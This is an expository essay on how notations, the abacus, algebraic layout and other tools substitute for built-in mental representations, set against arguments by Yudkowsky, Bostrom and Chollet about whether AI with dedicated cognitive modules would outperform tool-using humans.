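# Notations and tools as human substitutes for built-in mental representations

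## Built-in and external representations: what is being compared

Most people recognise a familiar face in well under a second, even in poor light, and cannot explain how they do it. To work out the shape of a protein from a table of its atoms' positions, the same people have to calculate. Myoglobin, a small protein that stores oxygen in muscle, has about 1,200 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each atom has three coordinates. To find out which atoms lie close together, a person with pencil and paper would have to subtract, square and add for each of about 720,000 pairs. At a minute a pair, this would take about four years, working eight hours every day. The table specifies the shape completely, but in a form that a human brain cannot use quickly.

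In practice, a biochemist loads the table into a program that draws the molecule, and looks at the drawing. Human brains have specialised machinery for a few kinds of information, such as faces and scenes. For much of the rest, people rely on written numerals, algebra, diagrams, software and organised groups of other people. Some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that an AI could have specialised machinery in domains where humans have none, such as source code or molecules, and would then be far better than humans in those domains. How much better depends partly on how good the human substitutes are.

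### Two ways for representations to be equivalent

A representation holds information in a form that a person or process can use. In *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), the psychologist Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, count both the data and the programs that draw inferences from the data as parts of a representation. In the cases they study, the data are on paper and the programs are in the reader's memory, so a page of algebra is of little use as a representation to someone who never learned algebra.

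They call a representation internal if it is stored in the brain, and external if it is stored on paper, a blackboard or some other medium. The term "built-in representation" also covers machines. It means a representation inside the system that thinks with it, which the system can use without consulting anything outside itself. It can be innate or learned, like the multiplication tables a child has memorised. An external representation is outside the person who uses it, such as a written numeral, a diagram or a molecular display. A cognitive module is a part of a mind or machine that specialises in one kind of information. The visual system, for example, specialises in scenes.

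Two representations are informationally equivalent if each contains enough to reconstruct the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, any inference that is quick and easy to make from one is about as quick and easy to make from the other. Larkin and Simon give the example of a set of points listed in a table of x and y values or plotted on a graph. Both contain the same information, but only the graph lets a reader spot a smooth curve, a peak or a sudden break at once.

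"Quick" and "easy" are inexact terms, as they admit, and both depend on the reader. Someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic letters and English in Roman ones will struggle with Russian in Roman letters, despite knowing the language and the alphabet. For computers, the ranking of table and picture may well reverse. A programmer who wants to know which atoms in myoglobin are neighbours doesn't need a drawing, and can sort the atoms into small boxes of space so that the program compares each atom only with those in its own box and the adjoining ones. If the boxes are slightly wider than an atom, this reduces the 720,000 comparisons to some tens of thousands without adding any information.

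### The case for an AI advantage

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) lists "new sensory modalities" first among the advantages that other minds might have over human ones. He uses "sensory modality" to mean a module that turns raw input into perceived features, as vision turns light on the retina into edges, surfaces and objects. Human programmers have no such module for code, and are "stuck with abstract reasoning plus compilers" (programs that translate code into machine instructions). He compares the human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time. He thinks an AI with a modality for code might beat people at programming while still being less intelligent than they are in general.

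Part of the reason is speed. Yudkowsky puts the brain's serial speed at about 200 steps a second. If a person recognises a face in half a second, the brain has time for only about 100 steps in sequence, so it has to do most of the work in parallel. Deliberate reasoning goes more or less one thought at a time, which is too slow to do the work of vision, even though people can reason about how vision works.

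Yudkowsky uses colour vision to explain what a modality does. The light that reaches the eye from an object depends on both the object's surface and the lighting, so a reddish object in bluish light can affect the receptors in the same way as a bluish object in reddish light. Yet people see an object as the same colour at noon and at sunset. Following the psychologist Roger Shepard, Yudkowsky explains this by the way daylight varies. Measurements of 622 natural lighting conditions varied along only three dimensions (light to dark, yellow to blue, red to green), and three kinds of colour receptor are just enough to correct for that variation. Natural surfaces vary along five to seven dimensions, so some surfaces that differ physically look identical. The visual system loses some information about surfaces in return for keeping an object's perceived colour steady.

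The counterpart for code would be to perceive two different-looking programs as the same algorithm. Yudkowsky's test case is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program finds the tenth number by calling itself to find the ninth and the eighth. Another keeps the latest two numbers and adds them in a loop. A programmer has to work out that the two give the same results, but a module for code would register it directly, as people register that a tilted chess pawn is still the same pawn. The module could not do this for all code, because no procedure can determine, for every possible pair of programs, whether they compute the same thing. Yudkowsky regards a module that worked equally well on any program as a probable design error. Modules are fast because they rely on regularities in the input they usually get.

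The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), starting from people with narrow deficits. People with congenital amusia, for example, cannot recognise or hum a simple tune but function normally in most other respects. Bostrom infers that the ordinary talent for tunes comes from dedicated neural circuits, since general intelligence evidently does not make up for their absence. There may then be other possible talents that no human has. An AI could have dedicated software for these, where people have to rely on slow general reasoning. This is one route to what he calls quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as a human one and vastly better in the quality of its thinking. He compares the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, and speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human cortex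 is unsuited to it.

The deficits are decent evidence for dedicated circuits in music and social understanding, but they are no evidence that code or chemistry has the sort of regularity a module could exploit. Colour vision can work as it does because daylight varies in only three ways, and someone would have to find an equivalent regularity in each new domain. People with amusia can also check a note with an electronic tuner or compare two melodies note by note on a printed score, though these methods are too slow for singing along.

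### Is a spreadsheet a "budgetary cortex"?

Perhaps people have already built the mental modules they lack, as external tools. Yudkowsky (2000) considered this in *What is a codic cortex?*, a message he sent to a mailing list in May 2000, two years before his paper. He asks whether Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has a sensory modality for chess, whether Kasparov has one, and whether a spreadsheet is a "budgetary cortex". He answers no to all three, and says the same of compilers.

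Yudkowsky calls the module for code a "codic cortex". A human who reads a program for playing noughts and crosses goes through it line by line, works out its larger structures, and then infers what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader loses track of the lines and ends up reasoning about what the code is supposed to do. A codic cortex would let an AI perceive all the code and its higher-level features at once, within the limits of working memory. Yudkowsky suggests that it could run each line on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, and treat the results as an image of what the line does. The AI could then perceive a missing safety check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife.

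Deep Blue fails Yudkowsky's test because it extracted features only from single chess positions, never from its whole tree of possible continuations. Kasparov had an ordinary visual cortex and had formed very powerful concepts about the positions he saw with it. Yudkowsky argues that a modality belongs to a larger system, where it supports concept formation and eventually introspection, and that "a spreadsheet does neither". He allows that a real budgetary cortex in an AI might contain some of a spreadsheet's structure.

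All this is true of a spreadsheet on its own. But the accountant using it forms concepts, and together they do make a larger system of the kind he asks for. Unlike the parts of a brain, the parts of this system are connected through a screen, a pair of eyes and a keyboard. Kasparov is also an awkward example for a strict view of modules, because he had no module for chess and still reached the top of the game, using concepts he built on a module for something else. A graph or a molecular display helps other people in much the same way, by putting unfamiliar material into a form their visual systems can handle.

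### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, centred his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" on the larger system. He was arguing against the idea that an AI slightly better than people at solving problems would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, and so leave humanity far behind. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

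Chollet thinks that human intelligence is largely outside the skull, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". Philosophers disagree over whether such tools are parts of a mind, but his point about performance does not depend on the answer. A gifted person 10,000 years ago could not read or write and probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet thinks surroundings explain the difference between that person and a smart person today, and that an AI with a superhuman brain and a human body would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a smart person does.

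Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, written by a programmer, makes a similar case about code alone. The author's first 10,000 lines were on punched cards, and a few lines in a modern language now do what took a whole box of cards in the 1970s. People got better at programming by inventing languages and ideas, while their brains stayed the same. The author grants that computers are quicker at the bookkeeping, but sees no reason to expect a special organ to help with the hard part, which is devising new concepts and understanding what the program is about. The author's assumption that people would have to understand how programming works before any AI could program turned out to be wrong, since language models learned to program from examples. The observation about languages still holds, and it even fits Yudkowsky's own description, in which the programmer has abstract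 reasoning *plus compilers*.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet does not deny that people depend on their tools, but asks why this should slow down an AI that has "continuous, high-bandwidth interaction with its own onboard cognitive tools". Such an AI could have the spreadsheet and the molecular model without a screen and keyboard in between. Yudkowsky cites DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and far surpassed what people had built up through game records and teaching. He also cites Kasparov's win against thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He attributes that win to the low bandwidth of human speech.

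We can learn little from either case about people with tools. Professional Go players do not consult books or programs during a match, so AlphaGo Zero surpassed people who had learned from external representations but were not using any while playing. The Kasparov game is about how well people work together.

On bottlenecks the two sides are plainly apart. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, calls human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. Chollet writes that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yet Yudkowsky does not think brains are the only limit either. Suppose, he says, that AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster and still had to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might then go 50 times faster. One can work out what that implies.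 If thinking takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times faster. For *k* = 1,000 and a fiftyfold gain, *p* has to be about 98%. If thinking took up only half the time, the same thousandfold speed-up would not quite double the pace. So a good part of the quarrel is about a proportion, and in principle one could measure it.

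### Why the dispute is about cost

The comparison cannot be about what is computable, because a patient clerk could compute anything a codic cortex could, given the cortex's rules, enough paper and unlimited time. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* traces the mathematical concept of computability to a paper Turing published in 1936–7. The machine he described reads one symbol at a time from a tape and consults a finite table of rules that determines what it writes, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. A universal machine can imitate any other such machine if it has that machine's rules on its tape. Turing later remarked that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline "is in effect a universal machine". Bostrom accepts the point in a note to his book.

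In practice, the clerk does not have unlimited time. At one step a second for eight hours a day, a billion simple steps would take about 95 years, while a modern chip completes them in about a second. The clerk will also make mistakes. With an average of one mistake per thousand steps, only about one in 22,000 attempts at a 10,000-step run would be free of mistakes. Doing every step twice and comparing the results would catch most of them but double the work. Slowness also discourages people from asking questions that would take a year to answer, though this effect is harder to measure. A chemist who can rotate a molecule on a screen may notice a cleft in its surface that nobody would have thought to calculate. The clerk also needs someone to supply the rules.

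Computers can carry out a billion steps quickly, so the slow part is passing information between person and machine. Each exchange, in which information goes from the person to the tool and back, requires access and translation. Access means reaching and reading the external representation, which takes time and effort. Translation means putting the problem into the tool's form and turning the output into something the person can think with, and it can lose information. At thirty seconds each, one exchange barely slows a task, but a thousand add more than eight hours. A built-in representation avoids most of this time and effort, though an AI that has to send its questions to an outside program still needs some of it.

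The AI's remaining advantage therefore depends on what notations, software and organised teams provide in each domain, and on how much time people spend and how many errors they make when consulting them and translating into and out of them. The final question is what advantage the AI has over a person who has the best available tools and knows how to use them.

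## Written numerals and the abacus

Over the past five thousand years, people have invented more than a hundred systems for writing numbers. Most can express 73 and 27 exactly, so they are informationally equivalent for numbers of this size. But they are not computationally equivalent, because a reader who knows both Arabic and Roman numerals will find 73 × 27 easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII. The cognitive scientists Zhang and Norman (1993) open *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* with this example and explain it by sorting the information in a numeral into what the reader can see and what they have to remember.

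### What a reader can see in a numeral

The simplest way to record a number is to put down one stone for each thing counted. This works well for small numbers. Anyone can see that six stones are more than four, and adding two piles means pushing them together. But 447 takes 447 stones. Most systems therefore put things into groups, and each part of a numeral has to show how many groups there are and how big they are. Zhang and Norman call these the base dimension and the power dimension. The middle 4 in 447 has the value 4 on the base dimension. It is one place from the right-hand end, so its power is 10¹ and it stands for 40. The whole numeral is a sum of such terms:

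447 = 4 × 10² + 4 × 10¹ + 7 × 10⁰

A number ten times larger needs ten times as many stones but only one more digit.

A numeral system can show each dimension by the quantity, position or shape of its signs. Three strokes are visibly more than two, and a reader can see that one digit is two places to the left of another. But nothing about the shape of an 8 indicates that it means more than a 3, so every child has to learn this. Zhang and Norman explain the difference in terms of measurement scales. Numbers have an order, equal steps and a true zero, and so do quantities of strokes. Shapes are only different from one another, so when a system uses shape to show a number, the reader has to supply the rest of the information from memory.

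A reader of Arabic numerals remembers what the digits are worth and sees from their positions which powers of ten they go with. Zhang and Wang point out in *The Integration of Internal and External Information in Numerical Tasks* that even deciding which of two two-digit numbers is larger involves both. There is some evidence that people process the two digits separately. In *The Effects of Mental Abacus Expertise on Working Memory, Mental Representations*, Lo and Andrews (2022) describe an experiment by Nuerk and colleagues in which people were faster and more accurate at picking the larger of 42 and 57 than of 47 and 62. The difference is 15 in both pairs, but in the second pair the smaller number has the larger last digit, which interfered with the comparison even though the first digits were enough to decide it.

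The ancient Greeks wrote numbers with letters, and the shape of each letter represented both dimensions, the digit and its power of ten. The letter λ means 30 and τ means 300. As de Viviés (2010) observes in *Éclairage cognitif sur la complexité des différents systèmes de numération*, the two letters have nothing visible in common, although both numbers contain a three. Greek numerals are as short as Arabic ones (447 is υμζ), but the reader has to remember which digit and which power of ten each letter represents.

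### Five steps of multiplication

Zhang and Norman show why this matters for calculation by dividing the multiplication of two terms into five steps. For example, someone working out 56 × 72 has to multiply the 5 and the 7, which stand for 50 and 70.

1. Find the powers. Both digits are one place from the right, so both powers are 1.
2. Add the powers: 1 + 1 = 2.
3. Find the values of the digits, which are five and seven.
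4. Multiply the values: 5 × 7 = 35.
5. Attach the power to the product: 35 × 10² = 3,500.

A step is external if the reader can see the information it needs, and internal if the reader has to remember it. When position shows the power, as in Arabic numerals, steps 1, 2 and 5 are external. People who learned long multiplication at school barely notice these steps because they handle them by writing each digit in the correct column. Step 3 is internal because the reader has to know what the shapes mean. Step 4 is also internal for anyone who has memorised the multiplication table. One sentence in the 1993 paper lists the external steps for Arabic numerals as 1, 2 and 4. This must be a slip for 1, 2 and 5, because it contradicts the rule stated just before it, and the next sentence says that a memorised table makes step 4 internal.

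With Greek numerals, all five steps are internal. The same product is written ν times ο, and the reader has to recall that ν is five tens and ο is seven tens before starting. Memorising the product of every pair of letters would avoid this, but the Greek system has 27 signs for the numbers up to 999. Excluding multiplication by one, there are 351 products to learn, compared with 36 for Arabic digits.

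Zhang and Norman apply their rule to Arabic and Greek numerals. Extending it to three other systems they classify gives the following results.

| System | 447 | What shows how many | What shows the power | External steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3 digits | shape | position | 1, 2, 5 |
| Greek | 3 letters | shape | the same shape | none |
| Chinese | 5 characters | shape | shape of a separate character | none |
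| Egyptian | 15 signs | quantity | shape | 3 |
| Russian abacus | 15 beads on 3 wires | quantity | position | 1, 2, 3, 5 |

Roman numerals are not in the table because they have a third dimension, grouping by fives as well as by tens. In the older style, for example, 447 is CCCCXXXXVII. The number of signs shows the quantity, but the reader has to remember that L means five tens.

This scheme gives every step the same weight, although recalling 7 × 8 is surely harder than seeing which column a digit is in. It also leaves out storing results, which is a large part of what paper does in a long calculation. The hard part of doing 56 × 72 in one's head is remembering the first partial product while working out the second. Zhang and Norman (1995) return to multiplication in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* as an example of a task in which people must keep combining what they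 see with what they remember.

The abacus scores better than any of the written systems in the table, and de Viviés agrees that it is better for calculating. He suggests that Arabic numerals won out because people could both calculate and record results with them, using only pen and paper. In China and Rome, people calculated with rods, an abacus or a counting board, then wrote the results in a separate notation.

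A larger base makes numerals shorter but tables longer. De Viviés puts the multiplication table at 90 facts in base 10, 380 in base 20 and 3,540 in base 60. These numbers are somewhat high, because 3 × 7 and 7 × 3 are the same fact for most purposes and nobody has to memorise multiplication by zero or one. Without the duplicates and trivial cases, the counts are 36, 171 and 1,711. The Babylonians, who used base 60, built each of their 59 digits from two simple signs, one for units and one for tens.

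### 56 × 72 in Arabic and Roman numerals

The philosopher Dirk Schlimm and the cognitive scientist Hansjörg Neth compared the two notations directly in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices* (2008), and 56 × 72 is one of their examples. In Arabic numerals, the usual school method looks like this:

```
     56
   × 72
   ----
    112
   392
   ----
   4032
```

The first row is 56 × 2. Six times two is 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. Five times two is 10, and adding the carried 1 makes 11. The second row is 56 × 7, written one place further to the left because the 7 stands for 70. Six times seven is 42, so one writes 2 and carries 4. Five times seven is 35, and adding the carried 4 makes 39. Adding the two rows column by column gives 4,032. The calculation uses four facts from the multiplication table and a few additions.

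In Roman numerals the problem is LVI × LXXII. One multiplies every sign in the first number by every sign in the second:

| × | L | X | X | I | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | MMD | D | D | L | L |
| **V** | CCL | L | L | V | V |
| **I** | L | X | X | I | I |

The fifteen products contain nineteen signs. Sorted by size, they are MM DDD CC LLLLLL XX VV II. The remaining step is to exchange small signs for larger ones. Two Vs make an X, which brings the Xs to three. Six Ls make three Cs, which brings the Cs to five, and five Cs make a D. There are now four Ds, which make two Ms. The result is MMMMXXXII, or 4,032.

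This calculation also uses four facts from a multiplication table (L × L, L × X, V × L and V × X), not counting multiplication by I. But for numbers below 100, the whole table has only six products, those of V, X and L with themselves and each other. A user of Arabic numerals has to know 36 products of two digits, as well as 45 sums. Addition with Roman numerals needs no table. To add XXVII and XVI, one puts the signs together as XXXVVIII and exchanges the two Vs for an X, which gives XXXXIII. Six exchange rules, from five Is for a V up to two Ds for an M, cover everything in the example.

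So calculating with Roman numerals relies less on memory but requires more reading and writing. To measure how much more, Schlimm and Neth simulated 10,000 multiplications and 1,000,000 additions in each notation, and counted how often the simulated calculator read a sign, shifted its attention or wrote something down. An average multiplication took about 33 reads in Arabic numerals and about 133 in Roman numerals. Their figures for addition are harder to interpret because the layout of the problems favoured Arabic numerals.

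Four times as many reads take more time and allow more mistakes. A person who misreads one sign in a thousand will get about 3% of multiplications wrong with 33 reads and about 12% with 133. These figures assume that the two notations are equally easy to read and that recall is perfect. Someone who is unsure of 7 × 8 might do better with the Roman method.

Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, take the 2008 study to show that the Roman system has "no limitations in principle" for basic arithmetic. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* says instead that Roman numerals do not support pen-and-paper arithmetic and that nobody used them for it. The first claim is too strong, as the example shows. The second may well be right, though there is little direct evidence of how people calculated with Roman numerals.

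People calculated on a counting board, a surface with lines for ones, tens, hundreds and so on, and spaces between the lines for fives, fifties and so on. Two counters on the tens line and one in the space for 50 make 70. The written numeral is LXX, with one letter for each counter, so a Roman accountant who had to calculate with one representation and keep records in another could translate from the board to the page with very little work.

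### Learning the two kinds of notation

The older Roman system is a sign-value system, in which a sign has the same value in any position. The Arabic system is a place-value system, in which the 1 in 12 and the 1 in 2134 have different values. Testing adults who grew up with Arabic numerals would not fairly show which kind is easier, so two research groups have invented new numerals for people to learn.

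Krajcsi and Szabó (2012) taught people the rules of a sign-value and a place-value notation, both in base 4. The learners were better at comparing and adding numbers in the sign-value notation. In *Learning Number Notations*, Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) tested whether people could learn the rules without explanation. They recruited 204 adults online and showed half a sign-value system and half a place-value system, both in base 3 with three unfamiliar symbols. In such a sign-value system, if A stands for one, B for three and C for nine, five is written BAA.

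The participants watched the first twelve numerals appear in order, half a second each, sixty times, which took about six minutes. They then saw pairs of numerals and chose the larger in each pair. Half of the pairs came from the twelve they had seen, and half from the next twelve, which they had never seen.

| | Sign-value | Place-value |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals seen in training | 89% correct | 81% correct |
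| New numerals | 85% correct | 76% correct |

Guessing would have produced 50%. Most people did well on the new numerals, so they must have worked out something about the system, since they had no other way to know the order. In a second experiment, 102 people watched a sequence with no system behind it and scored only 53%. On the numerals from training, the sign-value group was also about a tenth of a second slower, so part of its lead there could come from taking more care. On the new numerals, its lead was just as large, and the groups did not differ significantly in speed.

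Sign-value notation therefore seems somewhat easier to learn, even for people who use a place-value system every day. But Weiers and colleagues tested only comparison and ordering. Neither experiment covered multiplication, where place-value notation has its main advantage. People also learn a notation only once, usually in childhood, but have to do the extra reads in every problem.

### The mental abacus

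The Japanese abacus, or soroban, is a frame of rods, one for each decimal place. Each rod has one bead worth five and four worth one. Children learn to add and subtract by sliding the beads, and after enough practice many no longer need the frame and move the beads of an imagined one instead. Some can add, subtract, multiply and divide long series of very large numbers this way with extraordinary speed and accuracy, according to Lo and Andrews. Advanced users prefer the imagined abacus to the real one.

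A mental abacus is a built-in representation, because the person using it consults nothing external. It is also a clear example of someone acquiring such a representation from a tool. Like a graph, an abacus presents numbers in a form the visual system can handle.

An experiment by Hatano and Osawa (1983), which Lo and Andrews summarise, supports this account. Experts and non-experts memorised digits, did another task and then tried to recall the digits. The experts forgot more digits after a visual and spatial task than after a verbal one, while the non-experts showed the reverse pattern. The experts were evidently remembering a picture, and the non-experts the sound of the words. However, visual memory holds only a few things at once and loses them quickly, whereas a sheet of paper can hold a hundred-digit number for years.

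Abacus training takes a long time. Children in Japanese abacus clubs normally practise for one to two hours after school, up to four times a week. The 73 club students whom Lo and Andrews tested were about 11 years old on average and had 5 years of training. At four sessions a week for 45 weeks a year, that amounts to 900 to 1,800 hours. The basic skill comes sooner. A Chinese brain-imaging study, *Reducing Individual Variation for fMRI Studies in Children by Minimizing Template Related Errors*, included sixteen children of about eight who could calculate on an imagined abacus after one year. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans*, a review of brain research, cites an early study by Stigler and colleagues in which the skill depended mainly on practice, rather than on ability, family background or earlier knowledge of mathematics.

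Researchers disagree about whether abacus training improves anything besides arithmetic. The same review reports benefits for memory and general intelligence. Another review, *Cognitive training using the abacus*, found five studies in which trained children got better at arithmetic, and several that also reported gains in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. *Visuospatial working memory of abacus trained and untrained children* (Ansah, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 children in Ghana who took abacus lessons with 100 who did not, and reported a significant improvement in visual and spatial memory in the trained group. The evidence is not strong, because the study measured memory with a questionnaire and did not assign children to groups at random. Barner and colleagues (2016) followed children for three years and found no difference between abacus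 learners and other children on a spatial matching task.

Lo and Andrews tried to settle the matter with larger groups than usual, comparing 79 Japanese abacus experts with university students in Australia and Japan who had no abacus training. The experts did better only on tasks that involved arithmetic, including memory tasks with sums in them, and Lo and Andrews conclude that the benefits are specific to arithmetic. However, most of the experts were children, while the comparison groups were adults. An eleven-year-old who matches a university student on a spatial memory test is doing well for that age, so the study could have missed a general benefit. The age gap strengthens the evidence for an arithmetical benefit, since the experts did better even though most of them were years younger.

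The experts also seemed to rely less on breaking two-digit numbers apart. This is a little surprising, since an abacus keeps each digit on its own rod. Lo and Andrews had expected it, on the theory that people with enough practice come to treat a number as a single thing. The nineteenth-century calculating prodigy G. P. Bidder similarly said that 763 brought one idea to mind as directly as the word "hippopotamus" brings up one animal.

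### Tools that leave a skill behind

Donald Norman calls objects such as the abacus "cognitive artifacts". Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, defines the term as any artificial device designed to aid some mental process. In Nautilus' *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, divides these artifacts into complementary and competitive ones. After enough practice with a complementary artifact, a person can put it away and use a mental copy instead. Krakauer's examples are the abacus, the slide rule and the maps that cartographers know by heart. Competitive artifacts, such as calculators and satellite navigation, help only while a person has them. Without them, he writes, "we are no better than when we started".

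The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, finds these definitions imprecise and distinguishes the tools by how they present their workings. A person with a calculator can find 1,237 × 456 in seconds, but can't see the method the calculator follows and so has nothing to copy. On an abacus, the user sees and carries out every step by moving beads.

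The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* goes further than Krakauer and says that competitive tools leave people worse off without them, because the unaided skill withers. That claim needs separate evidence, since a tool can fail to teach a skill without destroying one the person already has. The institute also counts Arabic numerals among the complementary artifacts. This seems right up to a point. Most people who learned long multiplication on paper can do 34 × 6 in their heads, often by picturing the columns, but few can do 1,237 × 456. How much of a tool someone can internalise depends on the size of the problem and on practice, and many people who own an abacus never learn to do without it.

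For the comparison with an AI, the important difference between a calculator and a mental abacus is when the user spends the time. A person has to operate a calculator for every sum, while a mental abacus requires no tool once the person has learned it. If using a calculator takes ten seconds longer per sum, it takes 324,000 sums to recover 900 hours of practice, or about nine years at a hundred sums a day. Few adults have that much arithmetic to do, which may be why offices bought calculators. The same trade-off applies to any representation that a person might try to internalise, and it gets worse when there is more to learn than the ten states of a decimal place on a soroban.

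Calculator users still depend on what they learned from using numerals. Someone who types 1,237 × 456 but leaves off the final 6 will see 55,665 on the display. Anyone used to Arabic numerals can tell that this is too small, because 1,200 × 400 is already 480,000, which has one more digit. The calculator gives no warning, because 1,237 × 45 is also a valid calculation.

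## Algebraic notation and diagrams

Arabic numerals let a reader see part of what a calculation needs, such as which power of ten goes with each digit. Algebraic notation similarly lets a reader see the structure of a formula. In *ab* + *c*, the two letters that must be multiplied before adding *c* are also the closest together. Spoken algebra lacks such visual cues, so someone who hears "a plus b over c plus d" can't tell which of four formulas the speaker means. On paper, the length of the fraction line shows which one it is.

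The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that symbols let people take steps in reasoning "almost mechanically by the eye" that would otherwise need much harder thought. If he was right, notation works by letting people reason with visual abilities they already have. People have no inborn module for algebra, but they could be doing much of it with their very fast module for perceiving scenes.

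### Two accounts of reading a formula

Landy, Allen and Zednik (2014), in *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning*, defend a version of this idea against what they call translational accounts. These accounts hold that a person who reads *ab* + *c* identifies the symbols and their order, then ignores how they looked. The mind converts the string into an inner code, applies the rules of algebra to it, and converts the answer back into written symbols. Some psychologists think the code resembles sentences in a private mental language, and others think it is a model of what the formula means. On both views, perception only supplies the problem, and the mind simplifies it afterward.

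Landy and colleagues think vision does some of the simplifying. The visual system groups nearby marks, matches shapes and detects symmetry, as it does with any scene. A reader might therefore see *ab* + *c* as two things joined by a plus sign, instead of a string of four symbols. To check that *ab* + *c* equals *c* + *ab*, the reader then only needs to see that the same two things are in a different order. People also move symbols around on paper or imagine moving them. Schoolchildren often learn to solve *x* + *b* = *y* by "taking *b* across" the equals sign and changing its sign.

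The two accounts predict different mistakes. If the mind discards the spacing before it applies any rule, unusual spacing might make a formula harder to read but should not affect which operation the reader does first.

### What spacing does to the order of operations

Landy and Goldstone, in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?* (2007), tested this with 51 undergraduates, who had to judge whether equations like these are always true:

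1. *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* = *a* + *c* × *b* + *d*
2. *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* = *d* + *c* × *b* + *a*

The equations *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* = *a* + *c* × *b* + *d* and *a* + *b* × *c* + *d* = *d* + *c* × *b* + *a* are both true. If someone wrongly adds before multiplying, the first becomes (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) = (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*), which is usually false. The second becomes (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) = (*d* + *c*)(*b* + *a*), which is still true. So only equations like the first can be used to test whether a person multiplies first.

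Each student judged 240 equations, half of them true, along with 60 unrelated ones that made it harder to rely on shortcuts. Some equations had even spacing. In others, the spacing either agreed or clashed with the rule:

```
agrees:     a   +   b×c   +   d
clashes:    a+b   ×   c+d
```

The students got a reminder of the rule at the start, and a tick or a cross after every answer. Landy and Goldstone left out seven students who scored below 60% even with normal spacing. The other 44 did as follows. (The figures for clashing spacing come from subtracting the reported differences.)

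| | Spacing agrees | Spacing clashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations decides the answer | 93.7% | about 55% | 38.7 points |
| Order of operations makes no difference | 94.8% | about 93% | 2 points |

If strange spacing had simply made the equations harder to read or remember, both rows would show a large drop. Where the order of operations mattered, 43 of the 44 students did better when the spacing agreed with the rule. To score 55% when the spacing conflicted with the rule, the students must have applied the rule a good part of the time, because a student who always followed the spacing would have got nearly all of these equations wrong.

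Practice helped only somewhat. After students had had 240 answers marked right or wrong, the gap between agreeing and clashing spacing was still 14 points, compared with an average of about 20 points over the whole experiment, if the 14-point figure covers both kinds of equation. Some students realised afterwards that the spacing had influenced them, while others believed they had followed the rule throughout.

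The students may have taken the gaps in *a*+*b*   ×   *c*+*d* as an instruction, like brackets, so in another experiment Landy and Goldstone kept the spacing even and used letters that are neighbours in the alphabet. They expected people to group *p* and *q* more readily than *r* and *b*. The effect was much smaller but still present. Of 65 people, 36 did better when they had to multiply the neighbouring letters, 14 did worse and 15 did equally well.

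These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people discard the layout before they start on the algebra. They are weaker evidence that vision normally groups the symbols when the layout is ordinary, because people might use an inner code and still treat spacing as a clue.

### Do people see a product as one object?

Researchers later tested whether people visually group the symbols in evenly spaced expressions. They showed 150 adults expressions such as *w* + *a* × *c* + *f* online. After three seconds, two neighbouring letters turned red or blue, and participants had to say whether the colours matched, which required no algebra. People generally compare colours better within one object than across two, so anyone who sees *a* × *c* as a single object should compare the colours of *a* and *c* better than those of *w* and *a*.

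Participants solved two short sums, such as 4 + 3 × 2 + 1, that tested whether they knew the order of operations. The 78 who knew it were slightly better at comparing letters on either side of a multiplication sign, while the 46 who did not were slightly better with letters on either side of a plus sign. Both effects were small (*d* = 0.24 and *d* = −0.33, where *d* is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person). If the differences follow a bell curve, 0.24 means that about 59% of the people who knew the rule had the expected advantage, compared with 50% by chance. Each result alone was only just statistically significant, but the contrast between the two groups was much clearer.

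Among the people who knew the rule, those with a larger advantage were better at judging whether two expressions were equal. The advantage accounted for nearly 10% of the variation in their scores. This doesn't prove that they saw the answer, because three seconds is long enough to work out the expression's structure some other way and then direct attention to the product. In that case, an inner code would be guiding the eyes. The study also didn't randomly assign people to learn the rule, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

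### Mistakes that come from looking alike

Common errors in algebra are a different kind of evidence. Besides the correct rule *aᵐ* × *aⁿ* = *aᵐ⁺ⁿ*, many students also write *aᵐ* + *aⁿ* = *aᵐ⁺ⁿ*, which is wrong because 2³ + 2² is 12, while 2⁵ is 32. Students of logic who know that −(*x* + *y*) equals −*x* − *y* often turn "not both X and Y" into "not X and not Y". Landy and colleagues argue that an inner code should keep such cases apart because their meanings differ, whereas a visual system that treats similar shapes similarly would confuse them. They cite a study by Kirshner and Awtry, in which students avoided the exponent mistake if they learned the rules in a notation that made the correct and incorrect forms look different.

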